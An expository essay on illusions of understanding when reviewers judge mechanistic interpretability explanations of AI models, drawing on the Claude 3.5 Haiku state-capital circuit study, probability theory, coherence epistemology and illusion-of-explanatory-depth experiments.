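# Illusions of understanding in judging mechanistic explanations of AI models

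## What a mechanistic explanation claims and what its reviewer must judge

A mechanistic explanation of an AI model, or mechanistic account, is a claim about which internal parts of the model produce a behaviour and what each part does. Such explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies models from the inside. The field exists because developers do not write a language model's inner workings by hand. They design only the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025).

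A reviewer then has to decide whether to accept the explanation. The reviewer might be a journal referee, a regulator or a member of a safety team, and usually did not produce the explanation. Reviewers have an illusion of understanding when their confidence comes from how well the explanation reads and would have been just as high if it were wrong. The extent to which this happens with mechanistic explanations is an empirical question. Much of the relevant psychology comes from studies of laypeople judging everyday subjects, so it should be applied to specialists with caution.

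The question has become more pressing because AI systems now do much of the research that people are asked to judge. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on this in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. A Claude model did the rating, and the figure covers AI research in general, but interpretability is also being automated. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists automated interpretability as one of the field's six research orientations.

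### Activations, features and circuits

A language model splits text into small pieces, roughly words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The individual entries, called neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and therefore spread each concept over many neurons.

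Researchers have responded by looking for features: directions in the space of activations to which they attach a meaning, such as "Texas". In the simplest picture an activation *h* is a weighted sum of feature directions,

*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a direction and each α is the strength of that feature on the text at hand. Barez and colleagues regard this picture as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

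The word "feature" can mean two things, which a reviewer should keep separate. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle, which is the direction inside the model, from the content, which is what the direction represents. Anyone with access to the model can measure the vehicle, but the content is an interpretation. A label such as "Texas" usually comes from a person or program that looked at text on which the direction was active.

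A standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions. Its training penalises the use of many directions at once, so only a few are active on any given text. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to imitate the computation of one of the model's processing blocks instead of rebuilding activations. Features found with either tool may play no part in the model's behaviour, and Barez and colleagues warn that many features from sparse autoencoders may be non-causal or illusory.

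A circuit is a set of connected components that, according to its discoverers, carry out a task together. An attribution graph is a diagram of such a circuit for a single prompt. Its nodes are mostly active features, and the weight of the arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is the activation of *s* multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. In an intervention, researchers change an internal state and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Williams and colleagues, drawing on the philosophy of science, count support for interventions as a key virtue of mechanistic explanations, because someone who knows which parts are responsible should know what altering one of them will do.

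Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps. Researchers decompose the network into parts, describe what the parts do, and validate the descriptions. Most of what makes an account pleasant to read comes from the descriptions, but these are hypotheses until researchers validate them.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how it does this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. It is easy to believe either that the model takes two steps internally, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or that it uses a shortcut, for instance because it memorised a similar sentence in training.

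The team used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for part of Haiku, which gave them a more readable "replacement model". The best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, in a test that left out the easy cases. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add correction terms, which nobody can interpret, to make the outputs match exactly. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between word positions, without explaining them.

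From this, the researchers compute the attribution graph and prune it. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth, but it can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers then label features and group them by hand. For the Dallas prompt, this produces a handful of boxes in which "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and the two paths meet at "say Austin".

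So far, this account of Haiku is a hypothesis, though one based on a lot of measurement. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the graph describes the replacement model and only supplies hypotheses about the real one, and they call their published diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". For example, one of the features in the Texas group responds to text about law and government in Texas, a detail the group's label omits.

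The researchers intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and "say a capital" stayed largely as it was. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. The outputs also changed sensibly. Without "Dallas", the model named other state capitals, and without "say a capital", it produced words that were not capitals.

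For the best test, the team traced a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, and noted which features represented California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer, so the test distinguishes two explanations that a reader could not tell apart from the diagram alone.

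Some of the other checks are weaker than they look because the procedure holds part of the network at its altered values, which guarantees that some effects on intermediate features agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that validation is trivial in those cases and rely mostly on changes in the model's output. To their credit, they also fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects.

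The swap doesn't show how much Haiku's ordinary answer depends on the Texas step. The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypass Texas. There is good evidence that Haiku uses a Texas step, but a reader of the simplified diagram could easily conclude, wrongly, that Haiku gets to Austin only through Texas. The example was also chosen from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

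### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard names for two properties of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A mechanistic explanation is faithful, or correct, if it assigns to the model's internal parts the roles they really play.

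An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations. It is trained to produce text like a person's, and nothing ties that text to the computation it is supposed to explain. The same worry applies to natural language autoencoders, in which one model turns an activation into English text and another turns the text back into an activation. On Jacovi and Goldberg's view, the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful and has real consequences, such as one that tells a judge why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

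An explanation's practical usefulness does not show that it is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would trust the model more when it was right and perform better. The highlighting would still misrepresent what the model relied on.

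A smaller, real example comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who studied how Haiku adds 36 and 59. When they suppressed the features for the final digit 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. One explanation that fits this result but not the next is that, with the 6 gone, the model adds 9 to itself, which gives a final digit of 8. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise skepticism about such numerology. Many careful readers would probably have accepted the explanation after seeing only the first result.

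Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating its faithfulness. They argue that people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This is a good argument against treating a reader's approval as proof, but approval may still carry information, because reviewers can know something about a model without understanding it fully and can read the results of interventions as well as the explanation itself. Researchers need to measure how closely plausibility follows faithfulness.

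Measuring it requires an independent way to establish faithfulness, and the field is less settled on how to do that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that existing tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful and call for a graded measure. Sorting explanations into "correct" and "incorrect" is therefore a simplification that works best for specific claims like the Texas step.

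### Discrimination and calibration

Suppose a reviewer reads a set of accounts, some correct and some not, and states for each one how likely it is to be correct. Discrimination is how much higher the reviewer's confidence is on the correct ones:

discrimination = mean confidence on correct accounts − mean confidence on incorrect accounts

An alternative measure is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct accounts the reviewer would accept against the share of incorrect ones as the threshold for acceptance moves from strict to lenient. The area equals the probability that a random correct account is rated higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means every correct account is rated above every incorrect one. This measure depends only on the order of the ratings, whereas the difference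 in means also depends on how widely the reviewer spreads them.

A reviewer is calibrated when their stated confidence matches the share of explanations that turn out to be correct. For example, of the explanations a calibrated reviewer rates as 80% likely to be correct, about 80% are correct.

A reviewer can be calibrated and have no discrimination at all. Take 100 accounts, of which 80 are correct, and three hypothetical reviewers:

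- Reviewer A says 80% every time.
- Reviewer B says 90% for 80 accounts, of which 72 are correct, and 40% for the other 20, of which 8 are correct.
- Reviewer C sorts the accounts exactly as B does but adds 10 points to every rating because the accounts are so well written.

| | Mean confidence, correct accounts | Mean confidence, incorrect accounts | Discrimination | Area under ROC curve | Calibrated? |
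|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 0.50 | Yes |
| B | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 0.75 | Yes |
| C | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 0.75 | No |

Reviewer A's confidence matches the share of correct accounts in the batch, but it doesn't help anyone tell which accounts are correct. A's calibration also depends on the batch. If the next one contains only 40 correct accounts and A keeps saying 80%, A will be overconfident by 40 points and won't be able to tell from reading the accounts.

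Fluency has made Reviewer C overconfident, yet C still separates correct accounts from incorrect ones as well as B does. A rise in confidence is therefore not enough to show that good writing makes reviewers miss errors. Fluency reduces discrimination only if it raises confidence in incorrect accounts more than in correct ones. To test this, an experimenter needs both kinds of account and must know which are correct. That is hard to arrange for large models because nobody has a verified explanation to check the accounts against.

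Psychologists have documented two effects that could distort a reviewer's confidence. In the illusion of explanatory depth, people think they understand how something works better than they do, and discover this when they try to explain it. In the seductive allure effect, people rate an explanation they are given more highly when it includes irrelevant neuroscience. A reviewer of the Dallas account might overestimate how well they understand the way the boxes produce "Austin". They might also give the account credit for its 30 million features, although that number has no bearing on whether Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step.

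## When coherence and detail are evidence that an account is true

A reviewer can be right to give an account some credit for reading well. Fluency is evidence of correctness if correct accounts are fluent more often than incorrect ones. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often, and can be calculated with Bayes' theorem.

### How much fluency is worth

Take 1,000 mechanistic accounts, of which 400 are correct. A reviewer who knows nothing else about one of them should be 40% confident in it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 95% of the correct accounts read fluently and so do 85% of the incorrect ones. That makes 380 fluent correct accounts and 510 fluent incorrect ones, so the probability that a fluent account is correct is

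380 / (380 + 510) ≈ 43%.

Now suppose the reviewer instead has the result of a test that 90% of correct accounts and 20% of incorrect accounts pass. Then 360 correct and 120 incorrect accounts pass, so passing raises the probability that an account is correct to 360/480, or 75%.

The general rule is easiest to see in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | correct) / P(evidence | incorrect)

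The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is about 1.1 for fluency and 4.5 for the test. A reviewer who becomes 75% confident just by reading a fluent account is giving its fluency as much weight as a test result.

In this example, clumsy writing is more informative than good writing. Only 20 correct accounts and 90 incorrect ones read badly, so a badly written account has an 18% chance of being correct. A reviewer could therefore sensibly be suspicious of accounts that read badly while giving almost no credit to those that read well. But clumsiness stops being useful evidence if a language model polishes every account before submission. Once 99% of correct and 99% of incorrect accounts read well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reviewer's estimate should stay at 40%.

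### Why detail can make an unlikely story convincing

Most accounts contain several claims, all of which must be true for the account to be correct. "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone (the conjunction rule of probability). Five independent claims, each 90% likely, are all true with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. For ten such claims, the probability is 35%. If the claims tend to be true or false together, the probability is higher, but it can never exceed 90%.

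People often judge an account to be more probable when it has more detail. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda as outspoken, bright and deeply concerned with social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which can't be more likely because everyone it describes is also a bank teller. Their explanation is that people judge how well the description fits a type of person, and adding feminism improves the fit.

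Causal links have a similar effect, which matters more for explanations of mechanisms. In one problem, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, the share fell to 29%. Age seems to make the heart attack more believable by helping to explain it. In another problem, students ranked "killed one of his employees" as less likely than the same killing with a motive. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to an attorney who fills in guesses about motive or method, which make the case more coherent but can only lower its probability.

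Some evidence suggests that expertise does not prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants at a forecasting congress, mostly professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group gave 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break. Practising physicians made the error in 91% of direct comparisons between a rare symptom and the same symptom paired with a typical one. The researchers checked whether the physicians had taken the rare symptom to be the patient's only one, and 60 of 62 had not.

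Still, these were quick intuitive judgements, and a referee with time to do the calculations is in a better position. Training in statistics also helped when the comparison was easy to see. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a version of the Linda problem that set the two statements side by side, which is high for so simple a rule but far below 85%. A mechanistic account rarely presents the bare claim next to the embellished one, so the comparison is harder to see.

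Detail is useful because it makes an account easier to refute. Anthropic's researchers could swap the Texas features for California ones only because their account of Claude 3.5 Haiku included a Texas step. An account that mentioned only "some geographical processing" would not have predicted the answer "Sacramento". Suppose a more specific prediction reduces the share of incorrect accounts that pass a test from 20% to 2%. Passing then raises the probability that the account is correct from 40% to 97%, instead of to 75%. So detail makes an account less probable at first, but passing a test of that detail can raise its probability by more than the detail lowered it.

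### Agreement between independent witnesses

By the conjunction rule, adding a claim to an account can't make the whole account more probable, even if it makes the account more coherent. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used this kind of reasoning in 1994 to argue against a link between coherence and truth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* recounts. In the encyclopedia's example, Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety cannot fly. Those two statements fit together poorly. Then Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. The three statements fit together better than the first two, but they are less likely to all be true, because Rick's statement could also be false.

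Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson found the gap in this argument. Rick's statement came with his report, which is new evidence. The right comparison is between the probability of two statements given two reports and that of three statements given three reports. The second can be higher, so whether an extra statement helps depends on whether it has its own source.

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis described a case in which coherence is evidence of truth. He imagined fairly unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone is weak evidence, but their agreement makes the story highly probable, because witnesses who were wrong or lying would be unlikely to tell the same falsehood.

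Agreement between independent witnesses can be strong evidence even when each witness is usually wrong. Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit only 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. If one witness names John, the probability that he did it rises from 1% to 20%. If a second witness, who has not spoken to the first, also names John, it rises to 86%. A third independent witness who names him raises it above 99%.

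Coherence is evidence that an account is true when the information comes from sources that are independent and partially reliable. Bovens and Hartmann include both conditions in their definition in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, where coherence is the property that, other things being equal, boosts confidence in information from such sources.

- **Independence.** If the second witness merely copies the first, the probability that John did it stays at 20%. A little influence between witnesses weakens the effect without destroying it, as Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, points out. Errors also have to scatter. If every witness saw the same lookalike in bad light, they could agree on the wrong man without ever having met.
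- **Partial reliability.** If the witnesses pick names entirely at random, no amount of agreement moves the probability from 1%. With independent reports, the likelihood ratios multiply. A worthless report has a ratio of 1, and any number of ones multiplied together is still 1.

Laurence BonJour, who held that coherence is the ultimate source of justification, denied the second condition. He thought that enough agreement between independent witnesses would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if no witness had any initial credibility. Michael Huemer in 1997 and then Olsson proved that this cannot happen under the standard definition of independence.

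Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, accepts the proof but not the lesson philosophers usually draw from it. He describes an odd shadow in his son's room, a toddler who said something like "snake", and a six-year-old who said it again during a game. He took none of these seriously until he noticed that they fit together, and a search turned up a snake. He argues that noticing coherence can lead someone to start treating each report as relevant. This seems right as a description of how people learn which sources to trust. A reviewer with no opinion about a new method for finding features could reasonably begin to trust it when its results match those of a quite different method, provided the two methods are independent.

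Even when both conditions hold, reviewers can't rank accounts by how coherent they are. Bovens and Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of statements is more likely to be true, even when the sources are independent and equally reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their proof uses two sets of three statements. One set is more probable when the sources' reliability is low, and the other is more probable when it is high. A measure based only on the statements ranks the sets the same way at every level of reliability, so its ranking is wrong at some level. Olsson reached a similar result in a different way in his 2005 book *Against Coherence*.

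These results show that a more coherent set of statements isn't guaranteed to be more probable, but it may still tend to be. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, nearly all the established measures of coherence gave the more probable set the higher score in most cases. Critics have also questioned the assumption that coherence depends only on the content of the statements. A review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a witness who tells an improbable story several times. The repetition adds nothing, whereas the same story from several people would be impressive.

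### Accounts written as a whole

The parts of a mechanistic account often come from a single source, like repeated statements from one witness. One team, or one language model, labels the features, groups them and writes the text that connects them. The parts fit together because the author made them fit. Lewis wrote that coherence is no evidence of fact when someone makes up a set of statements "the way a novelist writes a novel". He said the same of an elaborate hypothesis from a theorist whose enthusiasm has overcome his judgement. Olsson adds that a good novel may be far more coherent than reality.

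A skilled author produces coherent accounts almost as often when they are wrong as when they are correct, so the likelihood ratio for coherence is close to 1. Agreement among five explanations from the same model doesn't help much either, because all five can share the same mistake. If someone labels an ambiguous feature "Texas" because the prompt mentions Dallas, the label will fit well into an explanation involving Texas, but the fit is little evidence of how Haiku works.

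Coherence can count in favour of a mechanistic account mainly because the account has to fit experimental results that its author doesn't control, such as a model's output after researchers intervene in it. The output "Sacramento" fit the Texas account, but the model could easily have produced one that didn't. The evidence is this agreement between the account and the results, and a reviewer can't judge how much agreement there is from how smoothly the text reads.

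How the author uses the results also matters. An author who writes the account after seeing an experiment can shape it to fit, as happened with the tempting explanation of how Haiku adds 36 and 59, which matched the first intervention but failed on the second. Selective reporting is just as damaging. Suppose an author runs five independent tests like the earlier one, which 20% of incorrect accounts pass, and reports only one success. An incorrect account passes at least one of the five with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and a correct account almost certainly does. The reported success should therefore raise a reviewer's confidence from 40% to only 50%, but a reviewer who doesn't know about the other four tests will raise it to 75%.

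### The feeling of understanding and the best explanation

Reviewers usually read until an account makes sense to them, without calculating likelihood ratios. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that this feeling is a poor guide to truth, although both scientists and laypeople rely on it. He attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once one knows it. Anyone who reads about the Dallas prompt is at risk of hindsight bias, because they already know that Haiku says "Austin" and almost any chain of boxes that ends there will feel inevitable.

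Trout's historical examples include Galen, who diagnosed melancholy as an excess of black bile, and the alchemists, who must often have felt that everything had fallen into place. Trout also worries that this feeling ends inquiry, because someone who is satisfied with an explanation stops looking for a better one.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen develops this last worry in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021). People have limited time, so they treat a sense of clarity as a sign that they have investigated enough. Real understanding makes it easier to sort things into categories, see connections and produce new explanations, so a system of ideas that makes these things easy will feel like understanding. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and the simple numerical targets of bureaucracies. Manipulators have an advantage in producing clarity because their systems don't have to be accurate.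 Nguyen is mainly concerned with deliberate manipulation, but an author or a language model could exploit the same weakness unintentionally, for instance if readers reward satisfying explanations.

Trout's historical cases show that false explanations often feel right, which is a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. The feeling is evidence of truth only to the extent that true explanations produce it more often than false ones, and a list of satisfying mistakes cannot show how large that difference is. If 95% of true explanations and 85% of false ones felt right, history would be full of satisfying mistakes, but the feeling would still provide a little evidence. Trout himself mentions successes, including Jean Perrin's confidence that molecules exist. Perrin was impressed that measurements of very different phenomena all led to the same number. His confidence was well founded because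 the measurements agreed independently, like the witnesses in Lewis's case.

It is less clear how far these arguments apply to specialists. Ylikoski, in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), argues that illusions of understanding may well affect scientists too. The philosopher Henk de Regt rejects Trout's argument and defends a pragmatic kind of understanding that does bear on what people should believe. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* compares Ylikoski's and de Regt's accounts and finds that both identify understanding with abilities, such as answering questions and making predictions. A reviewer's ability to predict the result of an unseen intervention is therefore better evidence of understanding than a feeling of understanding.

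Supporters of inference to the best explanation go further and hold that explanatory virtues are a guide to truth. They think people are often right to accept the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if it were true. In his 1991 book *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Peter Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation from the "loveliest", the one that would provide the most understanding if it were correct. He argued that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and that this partly explains how scientists weigh evidence. Darwin reasoned this way when he defended natural selection on the grounds that it explained so much so well.

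Probability theory partly supports some of these virtues. A hypothesis that explains six experimental results with one assumption has fewer ways to be wrong than one that needs a separate assumption for each. If the assumptions are independent and each is 90% likely, the single assumption has a 90% chance of being true, while all six have a 53% chance of being true together. Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence includes a similar principle, that an explanation is less coherent the more hypotheses it needs. His theory also gives observations some credibility of their own, so that a false account isn't accepted just because it is elegant.

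This defence supports only virtues that relate a hypothesis to independent evidence, which excludes pleasant prose. Bas van Fraassen also objects that the best explanation on offer may be the best of a bad lot. His objection applies with some force to interpretability, where a paper often presents one worked-out account and no serious rival, so being the best on offer is weak evidence that the account is true.

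### Whether a short account of a very large model can be correct

Simplicity counts in an explanation's favour only if the thing to be explained is simple enough, and a large language model may not be. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) questions whether researchers can achieve their goal of describing a huge model in detail, yet briefly enough for a person to hold the description in mind. An advanced model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, take up terabytes, at least a billion times as much as a paragraph, which takes up less than a kilobyte. If so much compression were possible without loss, it argues, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

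Compression may also discard the cases that matter for safety, since much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers. AI Frontiers cites work by Google DeepMind on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. After months of effort, researchers identified a group of components that seemed to carry out a particular task, but the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The commentary also questions whether a process that people could grasp exists. Drivers, for example, often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, and there may be no short explanation.

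Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that models which generalise to new data have internal structure for researchers to discover. Structure makes compression possible. An equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's movements, and a good explanation of a network would use the network's regularities in the same way.

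This works only if people can understand the concepts the model uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if it affects the model's computation and nobody can translate it into human terms. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism conjectures that such concepts are not a serious obstacle. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak form is true, but they don't argue that either form is true.

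The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people plenty of time, good explanations, memory devices and other tools, so they could be right even if no one can ever explain a large model in a paragraph. The argument from file size is strong against a short and complete account of a whole model, but weak against a short account of one behaviour, because most of those terabytes may have nothing to do with the capital of Texas. The sceptical point about unusual inputs still holds, because even if the weak principle is true, a safety reviewer may care most about the behaviour it leaves out.

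A reviewer can use Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of faithfulness to assess a short account. They call an account faithful, over a particular range of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's own, not just its outputs. They add that anyone interpreting a network must choose a level of precision. "On this prompt, Haiku uses a Texas step" is short and well supported. "Haiku finds state capitals by first identifying the state" is hardly longer, but it covers many more inputs, so the Dallas experiments alone can't establish it.

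## Experiments on how well people think they understand mechanisms

The main evidence that people misjudge how well they understand mechanisms comes from twelve studies that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University published in 2002 in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. They named the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. In the studies, they asked people how well they understood ordinary things such as zippers, had them explain a few, and then asked again.

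Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7. The training used a crossbow, with pictures of what an explanation would contain at levels 1, 4 and 7, as Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, describes. A 1 means little more than a vague image of the mechanism and a 7 means the equivalent of a detailed mental blueprint, according to Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?*. The rest of the procedure, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, both recount, had a fixed order:

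1. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items.
2. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, then rated those again.
3. They answered a diagnostic question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and gave another rating. For an air pump, such a question might be how pulling the handle lets air into the chamber.
4. They read a short explanation by an expert and re-rated how much they had known at the start.
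5. They rated how well they understood the item now that they had read the expert's explanation.

Participants' ratings of their prior knowledge fell strongly over these steps, and Ylikoski notes that they were often shocked by their own ignorance. The diagnostic question and the expert's text matter because people who only write an explanation have no outside standard to compare it with. Reviewers of a mechanistic account usually don't have one either.

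The fifth rating is the closest to a reviewer's situation, since participants gave it after reading someone else's explanation. But participants did not explain the item again afterward, so the ratings can't show whether their new confidence was justified.

### Mechanisms compared with facts, recipes and plots

The first six studies used devices, and the participants included Yale graduate students as well as undergraduates. Warning people about a later test made the drop smaller but did not remove it, according to the extracts in Skeptophilia's *the illusion of understanding* (2015), a blog post about the paper.

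Studies 7 to 10 tested whether people are simply overconfident about everything. They covered facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, narratives such as film plots, and natural phenomena. The illusion was similar for natural phenomena and devices, much smaller for facts and narratives, and absent for procedures. If a test made people more modest about any subject, their ratings for capitals and recipes should have fallen as far as their ratings for devices.

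Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, tested whether power makes the illusion worse. They found the illusion for devices again in three preregistered studies with 607 people. Power increased general overconfidence but had only a small effect on the illusion, which is some evidence that the two are different.

The last two studies looked for the sources of people's confidence. The illusion was strongest for objects whose working parts are visible. People may concentrate on these parts and neglect the hidden ones.

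People may also confuse what a device does with how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes this as replacing a hard question with an easier one. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker usually wants operating instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this idea on 83 undergraduates, who rated 15 objects and then explained a zipper and a manual air pump. Some students were given the original instructions to rate their understanding, while others were asked how deeply they understood the object's physical and mechanical workings. The more specific wording reduced the illusion by 0.6 standard deviations. The illusion disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zipper. The combined analysis treats each student's two ratings as coming from different people,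 so the result is less certain than it looks, but the effect was similar for both objects.

A good part of the original drop may therefore come from people answering one question before the explanation and a different one after it. This confusion can still mislead a reviewer. The labels in the Dallas diagram, such as "say a capital", describe what a group of features does. A reviewer who understands every label could report a good understanding of the circuit without knowing how one group of features affects the next. Reviewers would probably give more realistic answers if they were asked specifically about the mechanism instead of whether the account is clear.

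### The proposed causes and diagrams of a model's internals

Rozenblit and Keil suggest four causes of the illusion. Most of them seem to apply to attribution graphs too, but this is an extrapolation, because Rozenblit and Keil did not study AI models.

People overestimate their understanding partly because they confuse what they can see with what they know. Someone holding a can opener can work out how the wheel turns by looking at it, and may think they remembered it. A reviewer with the Dallas diagram on the screen can follow the arrows from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin" just as easily. The reviewer is arguably worse off, because the boxes in the diagram are groupings that researchers made by hand, while the visible parts of a can opener are its actual parts.

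People also confuse levels of explanation. When they learn that the brakes stop a car, the insight can make them feel that they understand the brake lines and pads too. An attribution graph has similar levels, with features beneath its boxes and activations beneath the features. Understanding the boxes is a real achievement, but it doesn't include understanding the levels below them.

A third cause is that explanations of mechanisms have no obvious end point. People know when they have named the capital of France, but they don't know what a complete explanation of a helicopter would look like, so they have trouble testing their own understanding. This problem is even greater with language models. Nobody has a complete explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku names state capitals, so a reviewer can't check the published explanation against one.

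The last cause is that people rarely practice explaining how things work, so they have few past failures to learn from. Interpretability researchers write explanations all the time and should be less affected, at least if they also find out when they were wrong. A regulator who reads a few of these explanations a year doesn't get that practice or feedback.

### Explaining a zipper lowers people's ratings of snow

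The usual interpretation of these experiments is that trying to explain how a zipper works shows people the gaps in their knowledge of zippers. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* by asking people to re-rate their understanding of things they had not explained.

They ran three preregistered experiments on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants rated their understanding of six topics from 1 to 7, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. In the first two experiments, all six topics were devices. The third mixed devices with natural phenomena and economic questions, such as how snow forms and how trade with China affects the average American. The second and third experiments also had a control group that copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything.

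| | People who explained / copied | Drop for the explained topic | Drop for the other topics | Drop after copying text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 240 / none | 0.39 | 0.54 | – |
| Experiment 2 | 156 / 172 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Experiment 3 | 119 / 145 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Ratings of the unexplained topics fell at least as far as ratings of the explained one. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that the drop was larger for unexplained topics, because the pattern varied by topic. But the results clearly don't fit the idea that trying to explain a topic changes only how well people think they understand that topic.

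People in the control group, who only copied text, also lowered their ratings, perhaps because they assumed there must be a reason for asking the same question twice. The drop for the explained topic was larger than the control group's by 0.17 points in the second experiment, a difference that was barely significant on a one-tailed test, and by only 0.06 points in the third. Many earlier experiments had no such control group, so some of the drop they reported may have had nothing to do with explaining.

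These experiments have weaknesses too. The groups ended up unequal, which suggests that some people quit when they had to write an explanation, and those who stayed may have been more reflective. Wilson also objects that participants gave all their second ratings on one page, which invited them to compare the topics. In Rozenblit and Keil's studies, by contrast, participants re-rated each item separately, right after explaining it.

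In Wilson's own experiment, people explained six devices and re-rated their understanding of twelve. Ratings of the unexplained devices again fell, and by more than those of the explained ones. The quality of people's explanations did not affect how much ratings of the unexplained devices fell. In a second experiment, part of the drop remained a week later, even for devices that participants had not seen before. Meyers and colleagues had expected the effect to be short-lived.

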